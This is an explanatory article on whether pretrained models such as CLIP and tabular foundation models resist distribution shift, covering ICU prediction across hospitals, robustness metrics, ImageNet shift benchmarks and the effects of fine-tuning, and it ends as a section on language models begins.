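# Do pretrained models hold up better under distribution shift? Evidence from tables and other data beyond images and text

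## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people later use or test it. Predictive models usually lose accuracy when it occurs. Large pretrained models for images and text, which learn from broad data before they are applied to a particular task, have a reputation for losing less than models built for one task. This reputation is not proof that they do, or that any advantage extends to other kinds of data, above all the tables that hospitals, banks and statistical offices keep. Researchers could hardly test this on tables until around 2023, when suitable pretrained models began to appear in numbers.

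Intensive care is a clear case of distribution shift. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used records of 25,062 patients from the university hospital in Dresden and 94,458 records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in the US. They trained models at each hospital to predict whether a patient would die in the intensive care unit, using 28 routine measurements from the first 24 hours. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. One of the models was XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees fitted one after another. On patients from the hospital where it was trained, it scored 0.897 in Dresden and 0.885 in the US.

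They then tested each model on patients from the other hospital. The Dresden models lost between 0.065 (logistic regression) and 0.115 (a neural network) on the US patients, and the US models lost about as much in Dresden. On a second task, predicting stays of a week or more, the US models lost more in Dresden (0.15 to 0.20) than the Dresden models did in the US (0.008 to 0.089).

Some of the reasons are visible in the data. In the US records, 7.3% of patients died, compared with 5.7% in Dresden. Patients breathed air with an average oxygen concentration of 55% in the US records and 31% in Dresden, probably because Dresden staff enter room air as 21% for patients without a ventilator. Albumin, a blood protein, is the most problematic of the 28 measurements. Its values are similar in the two hospitals, but the US models learned that higher albumin goes with fewer deaths, which agrees with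 the medical literature, while the Dresden models learned the opposite.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). For a model trained on Dresden patients, these are other Dresden patients held out of training. Test data from a different source, here the US patients, are out-of-distribution (OOD). The sources can differ in place, date, age group or any other respect.

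Here x is a model's inputs and y is the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x), as with the oxygen values. Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, p(y), as with the death rates. Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), as with albumin. Some papers call it Y|X-shift.

An invented example shows how these differ. A hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom half are aged 65 or over and 80 die. A simple model predicts a patient's risk of death from age group alone, using the death rate it learned for each group. The table shows this hospital and three others where the model might be used.

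| Hospital | Patients 65 or over | Death rate under 65 | Death rate 65 or over | Death rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |
| Label shift | 52% | 8.4% | 23% | 16% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 9% | 7% | 8% |

Under covariate shift the patients are older, but age carries the same risk as before and both of the model's rates remain correct. More patients die all the same, so p(y) has moved as a by-product. (A more complicated model could still go wrong here, if many of the new patients resembled few of the old ones.)

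Under label shift, the death rate doubles, but the characteristics of those who die and those who survive stay the same. Three quarters of those who die are still 65 or over, as are 48% of survivors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defines label shift in this strict sense, with the distribution of inputs given the outcome, p(x|y), held fixed. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) also changes, and an older patient's risk of death rises from 12% to 23%. In this case, anyone who knows the new death rate and has a model that gives sound probabilities can compute the correction without labelled patients from the new hospital.

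Concept shift is harder to notice and repair. The last hospital has the same patient ages and death rate as the first, so checking either would not reveal the shift, yet the model now ranks its patients backwards. Fixing the model requires labelled data from the new hospital or outside knowledge of what has changed.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) write that nearly all real-world shifts mix the three kinds in unknown proportions. Their paper, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, presents a collection of fifteen prediction tasks.

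### Pretrained models, and what is peculiar about tables

A task-specific model learns from scratch on data from the one task it serves. All the Dresden models were task-specific. A pretrained model first learns from broad data, real or synthetic, and people then apply it to many tasks.

In zero-shot use, the model gets no labelled examples of the new task. For example, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, can sort photographs into classes from the class names alone. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples from the task, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the labelled examples as part of the input. TabPFN, the best-known pretrained model for tables, works this way. The user gives it perhaps a thousand labelled rows along with the unlabelled ones, and it predicts the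 missing labels.

The choice may matter for robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a common explanation for losses under shift, which is that training on ID data biases a model toward patterns that predict better there than elsewhere. A zero-shot model hasn't been trained on the ID data, so it doesn't have this bias. Fine-tuning can introduce it. In-context learning plausibly can too, since the model infers the relation between inputs and outcome largely from the ID rows it is given. If albumin is associated with the outcome in the wrong direction in those rows, a network that receives only numbers can't identify the column as albumin and correct for this, but a language model that reads the column's name might.

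Tables also differ from images and text in their form. One table can mix quantities, categories, dates, codes and missing values, and someone has to decide how to encode each. Unlike the pixels of a photograph, a table's columns, such as albumin and heart rate, can be reordered without changing its meaning, so a pretrained model cannot reuse local patterns across tables as it can across photographs. Gardner and colleagues add that tables tend to hold features already extracted from raw signals, such as counts and coded answers, and that many are personal records, which developers cannot scrape from the internet as they do text and images.

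For distribution shift, though, the variables missing from a table probably matter more than its form. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, and people label such pictures consistently. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats covariate shift as typical of computer vision and concept shift as common in tables, where relevant variables are often missing. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease that depends on unrecorded lifestyle and social circumstances.

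Suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get some disease in every region, and that the table has no column for smoking. In a region where a fifth of the people smoke, the risk for a given row is 8%. Where three fifths smoke, the risk for an identical row is 14%. This is a concept shift, and a model can't learn the second region's rate from the first region's data, however well it fits them. If the table had a smoking column, the analyst would see a covariate shift instead, which a good model could handle.

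### Three measures that can disagree

The plainest measure of a model under shift is its absolute OOD score. A second is the shift gap, the difference between the ID and OOD scores. (Gardner and colleagues subtract ID from OOD, so a loss carries a minus sign; the gaps below are sizes of the loss.)

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, show how the two can conflict. One model falls from 80% to 75%, another from 90% to 76%. The model that ends at 76% has the better OOD score and much the larger gap. Taori and colleagues would like to call the other one more robust, but they saw that ID accuracy confuses the comparison. In their collection of 204 image classifiers, the 78 standard ones lay almost exactly on a line: a model's ID accuracy predicted its OOD accuracy. They proposed to measure how far a model stands above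 that line, and named the distance effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − b(ID accuracy)

Here b is the OOD accuracy predicted by a line fitted to baseline models. The line is fitted after transforming the accuracies with either the logit or the probit. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where p is the accuracy. The probit is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Both stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where each percentage point is harder to gain, and the transformed data follow a straight line more closely.

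An invented baseline, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.8, multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.45. For a model with 76% ID accuracy, the odds fall from 3.17 to 1 to 1.42 to 1, which is 58.7% accuracy. The table applies this baseline to two models of interest, A and B, and to two ordinary models that lie exactly on it.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Line predicts | Shift gap (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
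|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 66% | 58.7% | 10 | 7.3 |
| B | 85% | 72% | 71.8% | 13 | 0.2 |
| Baseline, 76% | 76% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 17.3 | 0 |
| Baseline, 95% | 95% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 5.5 | 0 |

B is the better choice for use on the OOD data because it is right more often, but A is more useful for studying whether a training method does anything beyond raising accuracy. B's gap is more than four points smaller than that of the 76% baseline only because B is more accurate, as both models lie on the same line. Along that line, the gap shrinks as accuracy rises, so a model at 95% has about half of A's gap with no effective robustness.

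A method can raise effective robustness by greatly reducing ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, a model's OOD accuracy minus that of the same model without the intervention. In their data, the two measures conflict for classifiers trained to resist deliberately distorted images. These classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, but for one common architecture the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also treats high effective robustness and high OOD accuracy as separate goals, both of which an ideal model would reach.

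A small gap can also hide a loss when the new data are easier. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, moved a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from one US intensive-care database to another. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.769, which suggests no loss, but a model trained on the second database reached 0.824 there, 0.055 higher. They recommend training such a local model for comparison wherever there are enough data.

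How far to trust effective robustness depends on how well the line fits. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found very close fits. For 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance on the probit scale. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line but not off it.

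They also offer a candidate theory, which models two classes as round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. For any linear classifier that is independent of the push, the probit of OOD accuracy is then close to α/γ times the probit of ID accuracy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. This is because, in many dimensions, a random push is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on. Broad pretraining data may contain information about the direction of the push, in which case the model is no longer independent of it and can rise above the line.

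On some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy do not closely follow a line. In a task with tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can make the relation negative, so that models with better ID scores do worse OOD. For tables the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found weak fits where concept shift dominated, while *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the relation known from older tabular models holds for nine pretrained ones on three datasets. When the fit is loose, a distance of a few points from the line is weak evidence that a model is more or less robust than others.

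### Accuracy and ROC-AUC when outcomes become more or less frequent

Accuracy has a further weakness, which matters a good deal for tables because outcome rates there differ so much between places. Let π be the share of patients who die. Then

accuracy = π × (share of deaths the model catches) + (1 − π) × (share of survivors it clears).

Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of deaths and 95% of survivals. Its accuracy is 92.2% where 8% of patients die and 81% where 40% die. Under pure label shift, the 60% and 95% don't change, so moving the model from the first setting to the second lowers its accuracy by 11 points, even though it distinguishes patients who die from those who survive exactly as well as before. Moving it from the second to the first would raise its accuracy by 11 points. Flores and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy across samples with different outcome rates is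 generally not meaningful.

ROC-AUC avoids this because it measures how often the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, which doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. Pure label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within each group, so ROC-AUC stays the same apart from sampling noise. In the experiments in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), accuracy changed with the outcome rate, while ROC-AUC was mostly flat, with minor fluctuations when outcomes were extremely rare.

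The guarantee covers only pure label shift. Fawcett and Flach (2005), replying to critics of ROC analysis, separated two types of domain and expected the method to withstand changing class frequencies in one of them. According to Flores and colleagues, label shift fits cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, but fits poorly where the inputs cause the outcome.

ROC-AUC can fall without any error by the model, because the patients have become harder to tell apart. The age-only model from the invented hospitals has a ROC-AUC of 0.636 both at the training hospital and under label shift. Under concept shift it falls to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. Under covariate shift it falls to 0.569, even though both of the model's rates are still exactly right, because most patients are now in the same age group and age separates them less well.

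ROC-AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low. Under label shift, the age-only model predicts a 12% risk for older patients when their actual risk is 23%, but its ROC-AUC does not fall. ROC-AUC also doesn't show how many alarms will be false. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a commercial sepsis model at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. Its ROC-AUC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of cases at both, 20% of the patients it flagged in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. The share was lower in Cleveland, despite the higher ROC-AUC, because sepsis was about a third as common there.

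### Comparison and contamination

Whether a pretrained model seems robust depends on which model it is compared with, and on whether that model had the same labelled rows and was tuned as carefully. In the Dresden study, the neural network lost 0.115 of ROC-AUC on the US patients and logistic regression lost 0.065. A pretrained model that lost 0.08 would have seemed robust compared with the neural network but fragile compared with logistic regression. Effective robustness makes the comparison explicit through the models that define the line, but it has a problem with pretrained models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual version relies on a single ID test set, which is not equally in-distribution for models trained on different data.

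The other question is whether the "OOD" test data, or data very like them, were in the pretraining data, a problem called contamination. Miller and colleagues use "ID" for the task's own training distribution but concede that pretraining on further data changes what the term means. The same is true of "OOD", because the pretraining data may include a hospital that is absent from the task's training data. The risk depends on the source of the pretraining data. A network pretrained only on synthetic tables cannot have memorised a real hospital's rows, but one pretrained on public datasets or web text may have.

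Even a modest amount of contamination can be misleading. Suppose that Model A had memorised the answers to 18% of the OOD test rows, had not been trained on any of the ID test rows, and otherwise performed on the baseline. It would get the memorised 18% right and 58.7% of the rest, for an OOD accuracy of 66%. Its 7.3 points of effective robustness would be due entirely to contamination.

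## Image classification: CLIP and the ImageNet test sets

The belief that large pretrained models withstand distribution shift owes most to the results of one model, CLIP, on one family of tests built around ImageNet. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, labelled with 1,000 classes, were the standard training data for image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers later assembled other test sets that show the same classes under different conditions. Before CLIP, very little raised accuracy on these test sets beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicted. Among the more accurate classifiers that Taori and colleagues collected, those that did much better than predicted were mainly trained on much more data than ImageNet, and even extra data did not always help.

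### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that went with them. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task, in which the model is given an image and has to pick out the text that belongs to it from 32,768 randomly sampled texts.

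Let s(i, j) be the similarity between the vectors of image i and text j. The model's probability that text j belongs to image i is

p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the texts on offer and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model favours the best match. Training raises this probability for the true pair and lowers it for the others. This is the contrastive loss.

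For zero-shot use, the user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the text network turns each phrase into a vector. The model then assigns a picture to the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's own. If the similarity is 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", and τ is 0.01, the odds favour "dog" by e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. OpenAI reported that CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

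### The lead on shifted test sets

Most of the argument relies on five test sets. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the process used for ImageNet's original test set, and differs from that set only subtly. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ObjectNet shows objects rotated, against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

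OpenAI wrote that CLIP narrowed the gap between benchmark and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet-trained models lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose 6. For the other sets, *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives comparable results for several models that share an architecture, a mid-sized vision transformer called ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in percent. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 (2025) are later models of the same kind as CLIP.

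| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 79.2 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 64.4 | 57.8 | 44.3 | 73.5 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| SigLIP, zero-shot | 76.1 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 90.2 | 45.0 | 50.8 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 69.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 83.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 |

SigLIP and the ImageNet-only model are the closest match in ID accuracy. SigLIP is 3 points behind on ImageNet but 40 ahead on sketches, 52 ahead on renditions and 18 ahead on ObjectNet. CLIP is almost 15 points behind the ImageNet-only model on ImageNet but beats it on every shifted test set except ImageNetV2. On ImageNetV2, CLIP has a smaller shift gap (6.6 points against 12.8) but a lower score, so the ImageNet-only model would do better on pictures that resemble that test set.

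ImageNet-A contains pictures chosen because an ImageNet-trained network failed on them, which puts other networks with the same training at a disadvantage. SigLIP 2 scored lower on ImageNet than its predecessor, which is odd and may reflect the set-up more than the model, since zero-shot scores depend on how the user words the class names. Neither problem comes close to explaining leads of 40 and 50 points on drawings.

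### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

OpenAI attributed the lead to the bias described earlier. Unlike zero-shot models, ordinary models train on the benchmark's data, which OpenAI called "cheating". OpenAI tested this explanation by fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's training labels. This leaves the network itself unchanged. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy over seven shifted datasets fell slightly.

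Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts, so it falls if ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy stays the same. On the invented baseline from the previous section, a model that goes from 76% to 85% ID accuracy should gain 13 points OOD. If it gains none, its effective robustness falls by 13 points, even though it makes no more mistakes on the shifted data than before.

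The result supports the idea that some of what a classifier learns from ImageNet's labels is useful only on ImageNet. It does not show that zero-shot use makes CLIP robust, because CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its training data, loss and use of language.

### Which part of the training mattered

Fang and colleagues tried to separate five factors: the number of training images, where the images come from, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line.

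To isolate the effect of text, the researchers needed a set of images with both class labels and real captions. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. This text contained the name of the class in 94% of cases. They then trained one model on the images and captions, as CLIP does, and another with the same image network on the same images and ordinary labels. Both kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

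Fang and colleagues' second experiment instead removed the text from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. The dataset, YFCC-15M, holds about 15 million Flickr images with captions. They started from a network trained on the images alone to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This crude substitute for CLIP reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's.

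That second result also counts against the simple form of the "cheating" account. Like any ordinary classifier, the substitute model trained on labelled examples of the ImageNet classes, but they came from a different and more varied pool. So learning the task's classes from labels does not necessarily reduce robustness, and the effect depends on where the labelled images come from.

The remaining two factors, prompts and contrastive training, contributed little. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Several contrastive methods applied to ImageNet's images produced little or no robustness.

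The remaining explanation was the source of the images. The experiments are well controlled, but their models were weak by CLIP's standards (the best one trained on the recovered captions reached 31.5% on ImageNet), so they can't rule out that language adds something at a much larger scale. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to the greater diversity of web images, but the experiments don't show how diversity helps. A model that sees many kinds of photograph might learn what a dog looks like well enough to recognise a sketch of one, or it might have seen many sketches of dogs during training.

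### Retraining without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested these two possibilities directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). Some of them had previously removed from CLIP's training data the images that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well, which ruled out memorised test pictures as the main explanation. But the cleaned data still contained at least 11 million renditions of other things.

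This time they aimed to remove the whole category. They worked with LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million captioned web images, and labelled 19,000 of the images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged by texture, because a photograph keeps fine texture while a sketch, painting or graphic flattens it. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. By this count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of the collection, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

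The sorting produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size and tested them on test sets cleaned in the same way.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
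| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions falls by more than half when the training data contains none. Accuracy on the natural test sets is slightly higher for the model trained only on natural images, so the filtering didn't simply produce a worse dataset. The same pattern held for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, with accuracy on most rendition tests at about 0.4 times that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Nothing in that range suggests that more natural images alone would close the gap.

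On the test sets made of photographs (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), however, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered collection. CLIP's advantage there therefore does not come from drawings. It might come from training photographs that show objects at odd angles and in cluttered rooms, since people post such pictures, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't filter for viewpoint or background. CLIP's two largest leads in the first table, on sketches and renditions, depend on similar images in training, but no such explanation has yet been shown for its smaller leads on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2.

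### Judging models by more than one ID test set

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet is not really an ID test for a model trained on web images. Suppose two models both score 50% on some shifted test. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 65% on ImageNet and 45% on held-out web images. The second was trained on web images and scores 45% on ImageNet and 65% on held-out web images. If ImageNet is the ID test, the second model looks more robust because it reaches 50% on the shifted test despite a lower ID score, but if web images are the ID test, the first model looks more robust for the same reason.

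Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. Models trained on YFCC-15M looked more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet was the ID test, and mostly less robust when a test set drawn from YFCC took its place. Their remedy was to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together, which replaces the line with a plane:

logit(OOD) = w₁ logit(ID₁) + w₂ logit(ID₂) + b.

For web data without class labels, they made the second test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names. They fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on web data, and on mixtures of the two.

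In the comparison between ImageNet and 15 million LAION images, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variance in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two ID accuracies together explained 98%. When effective robustness was measured against the plane fitted to both ID accuracies, the LAION models' average over four shifted test sets fell from 6.0 points to zero. Those models were used to fit that plane, so larger CLIP models that other groups had trained on LAION provide a better test. Their average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

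Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. The calculation supports this under their definition, which controls for accuracy on a second ID test set drawn from LAION. But if around a tenth of LAION consists of renditions, that test set probably contains some as well, and a model's score on it already reflects how well it handles drawings. Controlling for that score then removes part of the ability that the sketch test is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that their method assumes the two ID sets are close to each other compared with the OOD sets, and that the "OOD" sets may no longer be OOD for such models.

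Their analysis therefore points to the same cause as the rendition experiment. CLIP is about as accurate on sketches as one would expect of a model that does well on web images. The method requires knowing what a model was trained on, so it can't establish the cause for models whose developers keep the data private, including OpenAI's original CLIP.

### Shifts that web images do not cover

If coverage explains much of the lead, CLIP should do poorly on shifts to images that are rare on the web. An early sign of this came from MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits. OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of them correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and attributed this to poor generalisation to images that the pretraining data did not cover.

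A test set such as ImageNet-Sketch also represents only one severity of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the severity, for example by adding random noise to MNIST digits in ten steps. They trained some networks from scratch on clean digits, and used linear probes to adapt CLIP and networks pretrained on ImageNet to the same digits. All did about equally well without noise. At the mildest noise level, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 fell more than 40 points behind the same network trained from scratch, and the gap grew until the noise was moderate.

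When Li and colleagues rotated the digits instead, the pretrained models were slightly worse at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. They suggest that heavy pixel noise is very rare in the pretraining images and that rotation is more common. This fits the coverage account, though they did not search the pretraining data to check. Fitting the linear probe on mildly noisy digits as well as clean ones sometimes made the pretrained models much more robust to stronger noise.

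A further comparison used photographs of 15 kinds of bird, made progressively noisier or blurrier. The ImageNet-pretrained models were generally more robust than CLIP, by a small margin that widened as the images got worse. But the photographs came from ImageNet, so these models had already been trained on labelled examples of the same classes, probably including many of the same pictures, and CLIP had not. The comparison shows that CLIP can be less robust than a model with a much smaller training set when that set fits the task better. It is weak evidence that ImageNet pretraining protects better against noise in general.

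Li and colleagues also used linear probes throughout, so their results do not measure zero-shot CLIP's performance. OpenAI's experiment with ImageNet labels had already shown that fitting a probe to one source of images can raise accuracy on that source without raising it elsewhere. Some of the brittleness on noisy digits may therefore come from the probe rather than the pretrained features.

### Robustness or coverage?

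When the test styles also occur in pretraining, there is a good case that the gain isn't robustness. A model is robust, in the usual sense, if it performs well under conditions absent from its training data. CLIP's training data included millions of sketches, and a version trained without them lost more than half of its accuracy on sketches. By this standard, the test measures ordinary ID performance on a very broad distribution. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this view, writing that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

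The opposing argument is that distribution shift should be judged from the user's position. A museum might want to sort scanned drawings by subject but have labels only for photographs, so the drawings are OOD relative to its labelled data. A classifier trained on the photographs would probably fail, and CLIP would do much better. The museum would have no reason to mind that CLIP saw other drawings in pretraining. CLIP also kept its accuracy when near-copies of the test images were removed from its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers, and what it learned about drawings applies to drawings it has not seen.

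The benefit of coverage also seems to go beyond storing examples. In the rendition study, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Some knowledge passes from photographs to renditions, but it isn't enough by itself.

Whether the distinction between general robustness and coverage matters depends on what the user knows about the shift ahead. It makes no difference to the museum, but it matters to a factory about to install a new kind of sensor whose images look like nothing on the web. If CLIP did well on sketches because it handles unfamiliar images in general, the factory could expect some protection. If it did well because its training data included similar images, as most of the evidence suggests for drawings, the factory should expect little protection and should test the model on images from the new sensor. The distinction also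 matters to anyone trying to build a better model, because the coverage explanation favours collecting images from the missing conditions over designing a new training method.

### What fine-tuning does to the advantage

Many users fine-tune a pretrained model on their own labelled images, which can undo part of the benefit. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that effective robustness declines almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP tends to classify by shape, and that this tendency weakens after fine-tuning on ImageNet. This may contribute to the decline, since a sketch preserves shape but not texture.

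Fine-tuning on a large dataset changes a pretrained model's robustness without destroying it. The next table compares OpenAI's CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, again using Hwang and colleagues' figures. The last row shows a model conventionally pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of 14 million labelled images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
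|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 64.4 | 57.8 | 44.3 | 73.5 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.3 | 75.7 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 84.5 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 48.4 |

CLIP gains 21 points on ImageNet and 18 on ImageNetV2, stays level on ObjectNet and loses almost 8 on renditions. It now leads a conventional model of nearly the same ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 9 points on the five shifted sets, far less than the 52-point lead SigLIP had over the ImageNet-only model on renditions.

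Hwang and colleagues report far worse results from fine-tuning on small datasets. They took models already trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned each on one of eight shifted test sets, measured the change in accuracy on the other seven, and averaged over all eight choices. The model trained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points, while the ImageNet-21K model lost 5.5. The two models that started as CLIP, one from OpenAI and one pretrained on two billion LAION images, each lost about 38 points. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a smaller LAION model on photographs of cars, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.6% to 6.8%.

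A drop this large suggests that fine-tuning damaged the weights more than it traded general ability for specialised skill, and most of the drop came from the training recipe. Hwang and colleagues had trained every model using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.001. When they switched to AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION model's average loss shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8. Limiting changes to the weights also reduced the loss. The LAION model lost 2 points when only its last layer was trained. SigLIP 2, fine-tuned from its zero-shot form, lost 25.7 points under the original recipe but 3.1 with a penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for what it had already learned.

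The fine-tuning settings don't fully explain the losses. The original settings did little harm to the conventionally pretrained models, and a CLIP model pretrained on 100 million images lost 7 points where its two-billion-image counterpart lost 33. Large-scale CLIP models seem to be more easily damaged by fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues add that the two models that had started as CLIP still came last among the ViT-B/16 models under the gentler settings. That ranking appears to be based on how much accuracy a model loses, not how much it has left. The LAION model averaged 61.5% on the eight sets before this fine-tuning, so a loss of 4.8 points leaves it at about 57%. The model trained only on ImageNet had started at 43%.

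## Text: pretrained language models on shifted data

Researchers credited pretrained language models with robustness a year before CLIP appeared. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets. The pretrained models were transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and the researchers fine-tuned them for each task. These models included BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words in about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. The older models either counted words (a "bag of words") or fed ready-made word vectors into a smaller network.

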